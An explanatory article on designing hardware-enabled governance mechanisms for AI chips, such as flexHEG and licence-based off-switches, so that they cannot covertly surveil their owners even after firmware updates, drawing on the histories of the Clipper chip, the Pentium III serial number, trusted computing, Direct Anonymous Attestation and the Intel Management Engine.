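# Designing trusted hardware so that it cannot covertly surveil its owner, even after firmware updates

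## What exactly is the owner being promised?

Trusted hardware is computing equipment with a built-in part that someone other than its owner, usually a company, can rely on. Bank cards, games consoles and most recent laptops contain one. This small, guarded component holds secret keys, checks what software the machine runs and blocks certain operations even when the person holding the machine wants to perform them. In the past few years, researchers and legislators have proposed using similar components in the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) to let governments check where the chips are or limit what anyone does with them.

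A component with access to enough information to answer a government's questions can also be used to spy on the chip's owner, and whoever can replace its software can change what it reports. The "owner" here is the person or organisation that possesses and runs the hardware and whose data passes through it. The "authority" is a government, regulator, treaty body or manufacturer with some power over the security mechanism inside. Covert surveillance means passing information about the owner's activity to someone else without the owner being able to know. Designers have offered owners a guarantee against this, but its value depends on its wording, particularly on whether it covers software that hasn't been written yet.

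### An AI chip with a security processor

A cloud company in Malaysia might buy several thousand Nvidia chips and rent them out to AI developers. The US government wants assurance that the chips do not end up in China. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced closer oversight of the sale, deployment and use of its technology. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that emerging cloud providers outside the United States will have to run the company's Fleet Intelligence software. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses server telemetry and communication delays to infer whether they are at authorised sites, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

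Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as facility inspections, company attestations and location "pings" from the chip. The committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would allow a mechanism in software, firmware or hardware, or a purely physical one. In November 2026 negotiators were still working on the bill as part of the annual defence act.

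All of this is open, and the cloud company knows about it. But the hardware for something less open already exists. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small management cores each, and some of these cores power a "GPU System Processor" with access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). Suppose a processor of this kind were also used to assure a government that the chip is in an approved country and that nobody has trained too large a model on it.

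Whoever controls such a processor's firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components, controls the processor. An update can usually replace firmware, so the maker signs each version with a private key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key. Secure boot is the start-up check that lets a device run only firmware with an accepted signature. Rollback protection adds a counter that can only increase, and the device refuses firmware older than the version the counter records. All these checks depend on a root of trust, a small part of the device, usually fixed at manufacture, that must be trustworthy for the checks to be reliable. Attestation is a signed statement from the device about its identity or the software it is running, which someone can check remotely.

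### The flexHEG specification

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most explicit attempt to spell out what the owner of such a chip should get. It is a proposed security system for AI chips that would verify or enforce rules about their use. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, sketched the hardware. Several parties would jointly approve the firmware, and the chip would check compliance locally, removing the need for a central register of chips. David "davidad" Dalrymple turned the idea into a list of requirements in *flexHEG*, a talk published in February 2025.

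He started from three standard properties of a secure system. Confidentiality means nobody else can read the owner's data. Integrity means nobody can tamper with it. Availability means nobody can erase it or stop the owner from computing.

The specification divides confidentiality, integrity and availability between the two parties. The owner keeps confidentiality and integrity, so the hardware must not let an authority covertly watch the system, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". The authority controls availability. It can set policies that stop certain computations from running, and those policies must hold whatever the owner tries, even with secret help from a foreign government. Cutting the chip open should destroy it without revealing any data. The owner also gets some protection over availability, because the hardware may withhold computing only under disclosed policies.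 Dalrymple did not want anyone to be able to shut down someone's work secretly, though he allowed that a policy might contain some confidential material, such as data for security evaluations.

This split makes some sense. Owners will notice if a chip stops working, but they may never notice data leaking out through a security component, and they can't get that data back, so they need the firmer assurance against leaks.

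New policies might arrive as often as every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an emergency. The rules for approving policies should also be open to revision. The core functions should work even over a link that physically lets data in but not out.

The flexHEG design has two main components. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor between the AI chip and the outside world that observes the data and instructions going each way and checks them against the chip's updatable ruleset. The secure enclosure is a casing around both the processor and the chip that reveals tampering or responds to it by erasing keys or disabling the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, keeps the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it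 remotely. The system is still mostly a design. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power draw, but an April 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still rated flexHEG-based verification as needing research and development.

The guarantee processor needs access to a great deal of information to check anything, so the owner's privacy has to depend on how little of that information gets out.

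### What the promise covers, and against whom

Covert surveillance is different from compelled reporting, though an owner might dislike both. A government may order a company to declare how much computing it has done, and a flexHEG could help the company prove its answer. Petrie and colleagues expect users to send at least minimal information to others, sometimes freely and sometimes because a government compels them, though in almost all cases the device itself would not force them to. An owner under such an order knows what is being reported and can contest the order or move the work elsewhere. But covert surveillance might also be lawful, for example if a court secretly ordered the maker to add a reporting function and keep quiet about it.

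Remote shutdown belongs to availability, and the specification gives that to the authority on purpose. A chip that needs a fresh licence every three months stops when nobody issues one, which could ruin a business without exposing a byte of its data. (It can leak a little. If a chip halts whenever a training run passes some limit, and outsiders can see the data centre go quiet, they have learned that the run passed the limit.)

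A programming error that exposes memory to the network harms the owner as much as a deliberate backdoor would, so a useful guarantee has to cover accidental flaws too. Dalrymple is optimistic about eliminating software errors. He cites HACMS, a project the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that formal verification can produce software with no exploitable bugs. He is less sure about physical and electromagnetic attacks.

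Much of the threat analysis for these devices looks in the opposite direction, at owners who cheat. Petrie and Aarne spend most of their threat appendix on companies and states that dodge the rules, with Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent. The owner's own list of adversaries is different:

- The authority, which could use the ordinary update process to collect more than the published rules allow.
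- The maker, which designs the circuits and on most devices today holds the key that signs the firmware. It might act for its own reasons or under pressure from its home government.
- An insider with a signing key, or a thief who has copied one. Everybody else in the organisation can be honest.
- A foreign intelligence service. Petrie and Aarne point out that states may take part in designing and manufacturing treaty hardware, and could leave an enclosure open to one particular laser attack. They also worry about sabotage that quietly introduces errors into computations, in the manner of the Stuxnet malware. That would break integrity and leave confidentiality intact.

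These adversaries may have an easier job than a cheating owner. Petrie and Aarne observe that an owner might have to modify thousands or millions of chips to get around a licensing limit, while an adversary might need to modify only one to steal sensitive data.

### The promise as a noninterference condition

"No covert surveillance" is too vague to test. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a more precise property called noninterference. Party U is noninterfering with party V if no action by U can influence the outputs that V later sees (Rushby, 1992, *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*).

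The formal version runs as follows. A machine receives a sequence of actions, α, from various parties. Delete from α every action by a party who is supposed to have no influence on V, and call what remains purge(α, V). Now let V probe the machine with some action a, and write test(α, a) for the output. The machine is secure if, for every α and every such a,

test(α, a) = test(purge(α, V), a).

V gets the same outputs as if the deleted actions had never happened. This condition doesn't mention passwords, encryption or access lists, which Rushby counted as a strength. A policy defined by a mechanism gives no guidance where the mechanism proves inadequate, and an obviously insecure system can still technically comply with it. The condition benefits the owner because it also covers leaks nobody thought of, provided that "outputs" includes everything outsiders can observe, such as delays and electrical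 emissions.

Strict noninterference would forbid a flexHEG from doing its job, which is to tell outsiders something about the owner's work. Sabelfeld and Myers's *A Model for Delimited Information Release* addresses the same problem in password checkers, which have to reveal at least that a guess was wrong. It proposes a condition called delimited release, in which the programmer declares certain expressions whose values may be revealed even though they depend on secrets. If two sets of secrets give every declared expression the same value, an observer must be unable to tell from the program's results which set it was working on.

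Carried over to the chip, the promise becomes:

> For every firmware version F that the device would accept, and any two bodies of owner data x and y with D(x) = D(y), outsiders observe the same thing whether the device runs F on x or on y.

D is the declared function, which is what outsiders may learn. The comparison holds outsiders' own inputs fixed and excludes whatever the owner chooses to publish. If the device uses random numbers, "the same thing" means the same probabilities. The corresponding integrity promise is that what the authority sends in may determine whether the owner's computation runs, but never its result.

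For example, let D be "total training compute was below X: yes or no", with X set at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up AI training. Totals of 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 both give "yes", so outsiders must observe exactly the same thing in both cases. A total of 2 × 10^26 gives "no", so what they observe may differ. Firmware that always sends the correct answer but takes a few milliseconds longer when the total is larger would break the promise, because outsiders could use the delay to tell the first two totals apart.

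The device would hold far more than it may release. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations across a cluster, each device logs every chip whose work could have influenced its data. For a million chips the log is roughly 30 megabytes, and an exported result can carry a certificate describing it in detail. Under D, the device may release only one bit. Petrie and colleagues describe the intermediate step this would require, in which guarantee processors combine detailed records into a bare statement that a model took fewer than some number of operations.

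Even a one-bit message can reveal something it was not meant to. Sabelfeld and Myers describe a program that may publish the average of a list of salaries. An attacker overwrites every entry with one employee's salary before the program takes the average, so the program publishes that person's pay. Similarly, a later firmware version might replace the compute total with some other fact, such as whether the training data included genetic sequences, and then send an innocent-looking "yes" or "no". An owner who knows the true total would catch a false answer if they could read the message, but not if they saw only an encrypted packet.

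Truthful answers can also reveal too much when combined. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands write that a principal concern about any deliberate release of secrets is that an attacker might use it to extract more than anyone intended. Another of their examples is an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. Testing a series of well-chosen prices reveals the whole balance, one bit at a time. An authority free to vary X could use the same method. Seven yes-or-no answers, each halving the range, would place a total between zero and 10^26 to within one per cent of that range. Even if X is fixed, when the device reports daily on a running total, the day the answer changes shows how fast the owner has been working. So D has to specify the threshold, the period it covers and how often anyone may ask.

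The promise also depends on who declares D. In Sabelfeld and Myers's programming language, the declared expressions are part of the program's own text. If firmware worked that way, an update could include its own declaration, and a version that declared "everything" would pass. The owner therefore needs a D that stays the same across all versions, or at least a rule that nobody can change D without the owner learning of it before the new version runs. Advance notice is enough to rule out covert surveillance, but it doesn't stop an authority from openly demanding more each year, so an owner who also wants privacy should ask for the fixed D.

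### One version audited, many versions accepted

Suppose the maker publishes the source code for version 1 of the firmware, a competent team spends a year examining it, and attestation confirms that the device is running exactly that code. The owner has learned something useful about version 1, but the promise that the device cannot covertly surveil its owner covers every version the device would accept.

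Petrie and Aarne's sample update routine computes a hash of the new firmware (a short fingerprint of the file), counts the valid signatures from listed parties, and approves the update once there are enough. Neither this routine nor ordinary secure boot examines what the firmware does. Both would therefore accept any future version that the key holders sign, willingly or not, including one that spies on the owner.

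A mathematical proof is stronger than an audit but has the same limit. Rushby proves an "unwinding theorem" that reduces noninterference, a claim about sequences of any length, to conditions on single steps. Roughly, states that look alike to V must give V the same outputs and must still look alike after the same action is applied to each, and an action by someone with no permitted influence on V must leave V's view unchanged. Engineers can check those conditions for a given machine. A firmware update changes what each step does, so the updated device is in effect a different machine and the proof no longer applies. Engineers could instead treat the firmware as part of the machine's state and an update as one more action, but the conditions would then have to hold for every piece of firmware that a valid signature could let in, which is what the full promise requires.

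Owners also cannot always stay with the version they trust. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor might block the chip unless the owner installs an update regularly, for example every three months. Rollback protection, which stops attackers from reinstalling old and faulty firmware, also stops owners from going back to the version that the auditors passed. Dalrymple's fastest pace of one policy every ten minutes would produce more than 50,000 policies a year, and any policy that contains general-purpose logic needs as much scrutiny as firmware.

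Stored data makes the problem worse. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to have enough memory for months of logs, and they suggest that improved checks could later search old logs for violations that earlier checks missed. This would help catch cheating, but it also means that whatever well-behaved firmware records is still there when badly behaved firmware arrives. Strictly, the F in the promise should stand for a whole history of firmware versions, because one version can store data that a later one sends.

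The guarantee can cover firmware that nobody has seen only if it rests on something that updates do not change, such as a physically one-way link or a permanent bottom layer of code that restricts what later rulesets may contain. Petrie and colleagues judged such a layer most likely infeasible, at least on early devices.

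## Why have owners distrusted security hardware in the past?

Governments and chip makers have asked owners to accept security hardware several times since the early 1990s, and owners have usually objected. Outsiders later examined much of that hardware and often found faults, though not always the ones people had been arguing about.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary telephone. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to use the NSA's chip and recalled its original model. In return the government promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), by Matt Blaze, gives an insider's account of these events, as he worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories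 at the time.

In April 1993, the White House's *Public Encryption Management* promised that a chip called Clipper would provide substantially stronger encryption than the existing government standard. It also disclosed that officials with legal authority for a wiretap could decrypt calls encrypted by the chip.

They would do this through key escrow, an arrangement in which someone else holds a copy of the user's key. Each Clipper chip had a permanent secret number, its unit key. The government kept a copy in two halves, each with a different agency. Every call also had its own temporary session key. Before two chips could talk, they had to exchange a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained:

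- the sending chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, encrypted with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum that let the receiving chip test whether the field was valid (16 bits)

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. To listen to a call, agents recorded it along with its LEAF and used the family key to read the serial number. They took that number and their legal authorisation to the two agencies and combined the two halves of the unit key. They then used the complete key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call.

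This mechanism was public knowledge, but the owner of a phone couldn't tell when somebody used it. The unit key never changed, so once agents had it, nothing in the chip would stop them from decrypting calls recorded before the warrant or after it expired.

The standards agency NIST asked for public comments on the Escrowed Encryption Standard and received 298 from industry and individuals. Nearly all were hostile, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals objected that the encryption algorithm was secret, and one individual said it had a back door besides the announced one. NIST replied that the algorithm had no trap doors, and that it had to stay secret because otherwise people could build compatible devices without the escrow feature. Access through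 escrow therefore depended on owners being unable to examine the devices they had bought.

The NSA gave Blaze a prototype card containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. He wanted to know how the hardware forced senders to include a valid LEAF. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had one, but it lacked the sender's unit key, so it could not check the encrypted session key inside the LEAF and had to rely on the checksum alone.

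Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed that 16 bits were too few. A random 128-bit string has a 1 in 2^16 (65,536) chance of passing. A cheating sender could generate random strings and test them on their own card until one worked. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so the average search would take

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

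Sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds to forge the field. The receiving chip would accept the forgery, but agents who decrypted it would find random bits where the serial number and session key should have been. If both people were willing to cheat, they could more easily skip sending the field. The receiver's chip could generate one and feed it back to itself.

In June 1994 NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* answered that the search for a forged field took too long for telephone calls, as Blaze himself had said, and that criminals would choose simpler methods, such as adding a second layer of encryption. Both points are fair, and the flaw looks fixable. Blaze suggested using a 32-bit checksum and making room for it by omitting 16 bits of the encrypted session key, which wiretappers would have to guess. At 38 milliseconds a test, a single card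 would then need about five years to forge a field.

Blaze's attacks let owners escape the authority, but none let anyone spy on them. No one found the suspected extra back door, even after the NSA published the algorithm in 1998. Blaze later wrote that he thought Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum, because the key database was such an attractive target and it required expensive hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free.

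Nvidia has since cited Clipper in arguing against built-in controls on AI chips. For a designer who wants such controls anyway, the more specific problem is that Clipper made its owner send a message the owner couldn't read. Blaze worked out some of the contents of this message, the LEAF, by experiment, but ordinary users had to trust the government's description of all of it. A better design would publish the format of every outgoing message and let the owner decode it, and its enforcement would have to keep working once the formats were public.

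### The Pentium III serial number

In January 1999 Intel said its new Pentium III processor would have a unique serial number that software could read. The company expected this to make online shopping safer and help businesses keep track of their computers. Privacy groups expected websites to use it to track people online and launched a boycott under the slogan "Big Brother Inside". Within hours Intel promised software that would switch the number off by default, according to *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

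The switch for turning off the serial number was weaker than it sounded. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, explained that the processor had one instruction for reading the number and another for blocking further reads until the next reset. The hardware design was reasonable, but Intel left it to a Windows program to issue the blocking instruction during start-up, and any other installed program could arrange to run first and read the number. A setting in the PC's start-up firmware gave better protection, but PC makers didn't have to provide it, and Intel recommended that it leave the number readable by default.

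Others soon found ways around Intel's Windows program for turning off the processor serial number. According to Computerworld New Zealand's *Chip ID number continues to plague Intel*, the German magazine *c't* reported that software could use the processor's "deep sleep" mode to trigger a reset and make the number readable again. Intel disputed that the magazine had working software. But in a briefing for PC makers, reproduced in The Register's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000), Intel conceded that waking from sleep would re-enable the number on some PCs, and said its program checked every 15 seconds and turned it off again. In March 1999 the privacy company Zero-Knowledge Systems (1999) demonstrated a small program that captured the number while Intel's program showed it as off.

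The number wasn't much use to the companies that might have relied on it either. Schneier pointed out in *Intel's Processor ID* that a program that requests the number can't tell whether the answer came from the processor or whether the operating system made it up. The number might therefore expose honest owners to tracking without preventing dishonest ones from faking it.

Intel abandoned the processor serial number in 2000 and denied that privacy pressure was the reason. The Register's *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (2000) argued that the number had never threatened privacy and that Intel had handled it badly. That may be right about the number, which was not broadcast and had to be requested by software, but the off switch still deserved the criticism. If an owner distrusts the software on a machine, a privacy control and the light or icon that shows whether it is on both have to work below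 that software.

### Trusted computing and the owner override

When it dropped the serial number, Intel pointed customers to the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group designing a security chip for PCs. That chip became the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. It stores cryptographic keys and keeps a record of what the computer ran as it started up. At each stage the running software computes a fingerprint m of the next piece of software and sends it to the chip, which updates a register:

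new value = H(old value, m)

H is a hash function, which nobody can practically run backwards. Software that loads later can add to the record but can't restore an earlier value, so malware can't easily hide that it was loaded. The TPM can "seal" data so that it is readable only when the register holds a particular value. It can also sign the register's contents and send them to someone else, which is called remote attestation.

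In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that trusted computing would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. A film company could refuse to send a film to any machine not running an approved player. A word processor could encrypt documents so that only the same company's products could open them. A court could order the software's maker to delete a document that its author had refused to delete.

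In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, IBM researcher David Safford (2002) answered an earlier version of Anderson's arguments. He said that the TCPA chip only responded to requests and could not control what the computer ran, that the specification contained no list of approved software, and that the owner could switch the chip off. He added that the chip was poorly protected against physical attack by its owner, which made it a strange choice for copy protection. Safford was right about the chip, and by the 2003 version Anderson was also describing it as a passive monitor. But Anderson's main worry still holds, because owners can lose control even with a passive chip if banks, employers and film companies refuse to deal with machines whose attestations they don't like.

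Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, accepted that PCs needed better protection for keys and tried to remove just the part that worked against owners. Boing Boing published an early version of his idea in *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), and Schoen developed it in *Trusted Computing* (2003). His proposal, called owner override, would let an owner physically present at the computer tell the chip to sign an attestation describing any software the owner chose, whether or not the description was true. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal tampering that the owner hadn't approved. But a film company could no longer be sure what was running. *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), published on the computer scientist Ed Felten's blog Freedom to Tinker, supported the proposal and argued that it would keep most of the security benefits.

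An attestation the owner can forge is worthless to anyone who doesn't already trust the owner. It still suits a company checking its own laptops, because the company is the owner, but it doesn't suit an online game trying to exclude cheats, and it would be useless to a government trying to verify a limit on AI training. Honest owners also can no longer prove to a sceptic that they are telling the truth.

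An AI chip meant to satisfy an outside authority therefore can't have owner override in Schoen's form. It could have a weaker version that lets the owner read each attestation and refuse to send it, but not alter it. Owners may lose a lot by refusing. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, warned that even opt-in systems can reduce owners' control, and privacy campaigners had said much the same about websites that might demand a Pentium serial number. But the weaker version would at least let owners know what information is leaving the chip, which is the main thing a guarantee against covert surveillance has to provide.

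### Proving that a chip is genuine without saying which chip it is

Remote attestation had a second privacy problem. A verifier wants proof that a signature comes from a real TPM and not from software imitating one. The simplest proof is a certificate unique to each chip, but it identifies the chip to every verifier, and verifiers can share what they know about it. *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing* describes the same problem for other devices, including graphics chips.

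The TPM's permanent identity is its endorsement key, a key pair that usually dates from manufacture. Safford said IBM had not recorded any of its chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked it to. He described the original privacy safeguard, a "privacy CA", as an intermediary of the user's choice that would check the endorsement key and then certify a temporary identity for the chip. But the intermediary can link every temporary identity it certifies to the chip behind it, and somebody can demand or steal any records it keeps.

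Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, removed the need for that trusted intermediary. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The chip generates a secret number, f, which it never reveals.
2. The chip joins the group of genuine chips. It contacts an issuer, such as its manufacturer, and uses its endorsement key to show that it is genuine. It also sends a commitment to f, a value that fixes f without disclosing it. The issuer signs this, and the chip ends up with a certificate on a number that the issuer has never seen.
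3. A verifier later asks for proof and sends a fresh random challenge. The chip can't simply show its certificate, because showing the same one twice would identify it. With help from the PC, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the verifier that the chip holds some certified secret and reveals neither the secret nor the certificate. The proof also covers the challenge, so nobody can record it and reuse it, and the temporary key that will sign the chip's attestations.
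4. The chip sends a pseudonym, N = ζ^f mod p, where p is a large prime and ζ (zeta) is a number agreed for the purpose. It proves that the f in this formula is the certified one.
5. The verifier checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It then consults a list of secrets that people have extracted from broken chips. For each listed secret f′ it computes ζ^f′ mod p, and if the result equals N it rejects the chip.

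How much privacy the owner gets depends on how ζ is chosen. If the chip picks a new random ζ each time, its pseudonyms look unrelated, and a verifier can't tell two visits by one chip from single visits by two chips. If ζ is derived from the verifier's name, the chip has the same pseudonym every time it returns to that verifier and a different one elsewhere. A verifier may want this, because thousands of requests under one pseudonym suggest that someone has copied a chip's secret. Using a single ζ for everybody would give almost no privacy. In all these cases, there is no master key that lets the issuer or a court work out afterwards which chip made a signature.

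The scheme hides less than its name suggests. The verifier learns who issued the certificate and what software is running, which may be enough to identify an unusual machine. It can also see the network address and the timing of requests. If a company is the only customer in its country with a certain kind of chip, being anonymous among the owners of that chip gives it little protection. The scheme also depends on the chip generating its random numbers as specified, which the owner can't observe.

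The cryptography also needed repairs. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, showed how corrupt administrators could violate users' privacy. Their later article, *Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes*, used automated reasoning to find a vulnerability that even a passive observer could exploit, then gave a corrected version and a proof in a simplified mathematical model. Brickell and his co-authors had published a security proof for the original scheme, so "provably secure" means only that a scheme meets a particular definition of security.

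For AI chips, this method suits questions that don't depend on the chip's identity, such as whether a result came from genuine hardware running approved firmware. It can't help much with location tracking, since an authority looking for smuggled chips wants to know which chip is where.

### The Intel Management Engine

Unlike a TPM, which waits for requests, the Intel Management Engine is a separate computer inside the PC, with its own processor and firmware, and it can keep working while the PC appears to be off. Businesses manage and repair PCs remotely with Active Management Technology, software that runs on the engine. According to the security company Positive Technologies, the engine has access to practically all the data on the computer because it sits in the chip that carries almost all communication between the main processor and external devices. The guarantee processor in a flexHEG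 would have similar access to an AI chip.

Intel signs the firmware for its Management Engine and doesn't publish the source code. Owners can't replace the firmware with something they trust more. Free-software activists warned for years that the engine could serve as a back door, and in 2017 researchers showed that its protections had serious flaws.

In May 2017, a flaw in Intel's remote-management software became public. An attacker could pass the login check by sending an empty response. Trend Micro's *Mitigating an Intel Management Engine Vulnerability* describes the flaw as a way to gain privileges and a particular risk to corporate networks. Intel had a fix, but owners had to wait for their PC's manufacturer to pass it on. In May, Toshiba had patches for only some of its affected machines, with the rest expected by July, according to the vulnerability clearing house CERT/CC (2017).

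A more fundamental problem emerged that autumn. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies had found a buffer overflow, a common error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The flaw let an attacker run unsigned code on the engine itself in many Intel chips shipped since 2015. Positive Technologies' *PT-2017-12* (2017) records that Intel received the details on 26 July and released a fix on 20 November. eWeek's *Intel Issues Critical Firmware Update for Management Engine Flaws* reported that Intel had reviewed the firmware by then and that its update covered eight vulnerabilities.

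Intel warned in an advisory, quoted in Firmware Security's *Intel Management Engine Critical Firmware Update*, that a successful attacker could run code unseen by the user or the operating system. The attacker could also impersonate the engine, which would cast doubt on its attestations. Intel said all but one of the flaws required local or physical access to the machine. Still, an ordinary bug had defeated the signature check that was supposed to guarantee that only Intel's code ran on the engine.

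Owners couldn't remove the engine entirely, because without its firmware many PCs shut down after half an hour or don't start at all. They have two partial remedies. One is me_cleaner, a free program by Nicola Corna that deletes most of the firmware and leaves the parts the PC needs to start. The other is an undocumented setting, reported by Ermolov and Goryachy in August 2017, that halts the engine once it has helped start the machine. The setting is named after High Assurance Platform, a US government programme for secure computers. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting at the request of equipment makers whose customers were evaluating the programme, but said it had done only limited testing and did not officially support the setting. Some laptop makers have since sold machines with the engine disabled in this way. Both remedies leave some of Intel's code running at start-up, and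 the setting works only if the engine's firmware acts on it.

None of this proves that Intel built a deliberate back door. The company denies designing back doors into its products, and no one has published evidence to the contrary. The government setting is suggestive, but a cautious agency would want to switch off any powerful component it didn't need. The 2017 flaws look like ordinary mistakes, but a careful saboteur would make deliberate flaws look the same, so they can't settle the question. Without the source code, an owner has to rely on Intel's word. Publishing the code would have helped, though owners would still have needed a way to check that the engine in their own machine was running it.

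## Can the mechanism do its job without sending anything out?

The Intel Management Engine worried people because it combined wide access to the PC with a way to reach the network. A security component that lacked either would be much less dangerous, whatever its firmware did, because it would have little to report or no way to report it. Proposals for AI chips differ widely in how much access and connectivity they give such a component.

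### From a licence check to a full log

The embedded off-switch needs the least information. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each AI chip. Each block does a minor but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps a usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. The block stops working when the allowance is zero, which makes the chip's results useless. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100.

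The owner's data passes through the blocks because they do part of the chip's work, but they only have to count operations. They don't need to identify the model or record anything about it. Their logic and the authority's public key are wired into the chip, so a firmware update can't give them new functions.

The blocks have to send something out. To stop an owner from reusing a licence, each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and waits for a licence signed for that number. The nonces go, probably via the owner, to the authority, which sends back the licences. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes and accepts that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centres, which have no outside network connection.

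He also suggests that a microcontroller already on the chip could collect the nonces, and that its security matters less because the blocks don't rely on anything outside themselves. This is true for the authority, since a corrupted microcontroller still can't forge a licence. But its security matters no less to the owner, because on an Nvidia chip the microcontroller may have access to everything in memory, and its firmware can change.

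One variant could remove the outgoing message. The block makes its nonce from its permanent ID and a count of the licences it has already used, instead of a random number. The count is stored in write-once memory bits, and 2,000 of these would cover five years of daily licences. Petrie proposes this because random number generators are hard to check. But an authority that kept a list of block IDs and past licences could also work out the next nonce, so the chip wouldn't need to send it.

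*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licences that work in much the same way. Each licence names one device and carries a serial number, and the device rejects old numbers. A chip that sends nothing out is less convenient after a power cut, because its allowance may have reset to zero and the authority doesn't know to send another licence. The authority could issue spare licences, but owners might stockpile them and use them all at once. Expiry dates would prevent that if the chip had a reliable clock.

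A licence can stop a chip, but showing what the chip did requires the guarantee processor in a flexHEG to have access to the workload itself. The processor checks compliance on the device and, in Petrie and Aarne's design, produces a short signed certificate that the owner can show to others or keep. This works best for things a processor can measure, such as clock cycles, power use or the number of chips working together. Guessing the type of workload from its general pattern is less reliable, and a developer whose work triggers a false alarm may have to reveal that work to prove compliance. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could instead reproduce the false alarm with a harmless example. They also suggest having a language model review the records on the device, which could allow a fairly sophisticated inspection without the records leaving it.

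Small design choices affect how much information leaves the hardware. Before the chips in a cluster can exchange encrypted data, each needs the others' public keys. In one version of Petrie and Aarne's protocol, the guarantee processor requests the keys and permission to connect from an outside governance system, and the request reveals how the owner has arranged the cluster. In the other version, the processor looks up the keys in a local table. Nvidia already supports such a table for checking attestations on air-gapped machines.

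The most revealing designs keep a full log. The device takes snapshots of the AI chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each one. The owner later gives an auditor the matching snapshots, plus the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The auditor can then answer almost any question about a training run, but also receives the model. Petrie and Aarne offer two less revealing versions. Regulators could receive the logs after a delay, when the secrets in them have lost some of their value, or the owner could keep the logs on site, like an aircraft's flight recorder, and hand them over only after an incident. The second option is better for the owner, provided that later firmware has no way to send the logs.

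### One-way links and air-gapped machines

A data diode can guarantee that a device will stay silent, which a software setting can't do because an update can change the setting. The most common kind is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, according to OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026). The receiving side has no transmitter, and new firmware can't add one. There is also no second fibre for a return signal. In the product covered by one *Data Diode Security Target*, the two ends are separate circuit boards with their own power supplies, and the optical module on the sending board contains only a transmitter.

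Factories use diodes to let readings out of an industrial network while keeping attackers from getting in. The owner of an AI chip would turn the diode round, so that rules could come in and nothing could go out:

1. The authority signs a new ruleset or a batch of licences, with a version number and an expiry date.
2. It broadcasts them, repeating each message because receivers can't ask for a missing piece. It doesn't need to know who is listening.
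3. A computer belonging to the owner picks up the broadcast and passes it through the diode.
4. The guarantee processor checks the signatures and version number and applies the new rules.
5. If nothing valid arrives before the old rules expire, the chip stops or falls back to a limited set of permitted work.

Enforcement depends mostly on the licence's expiry date. An owner can always block an incoming order to stop, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The broadcast also doesn't have to arrive over a network. Petrie suggests that people could carry licences on storage devices in an emergency, and an air-gapped site could do this routinely.

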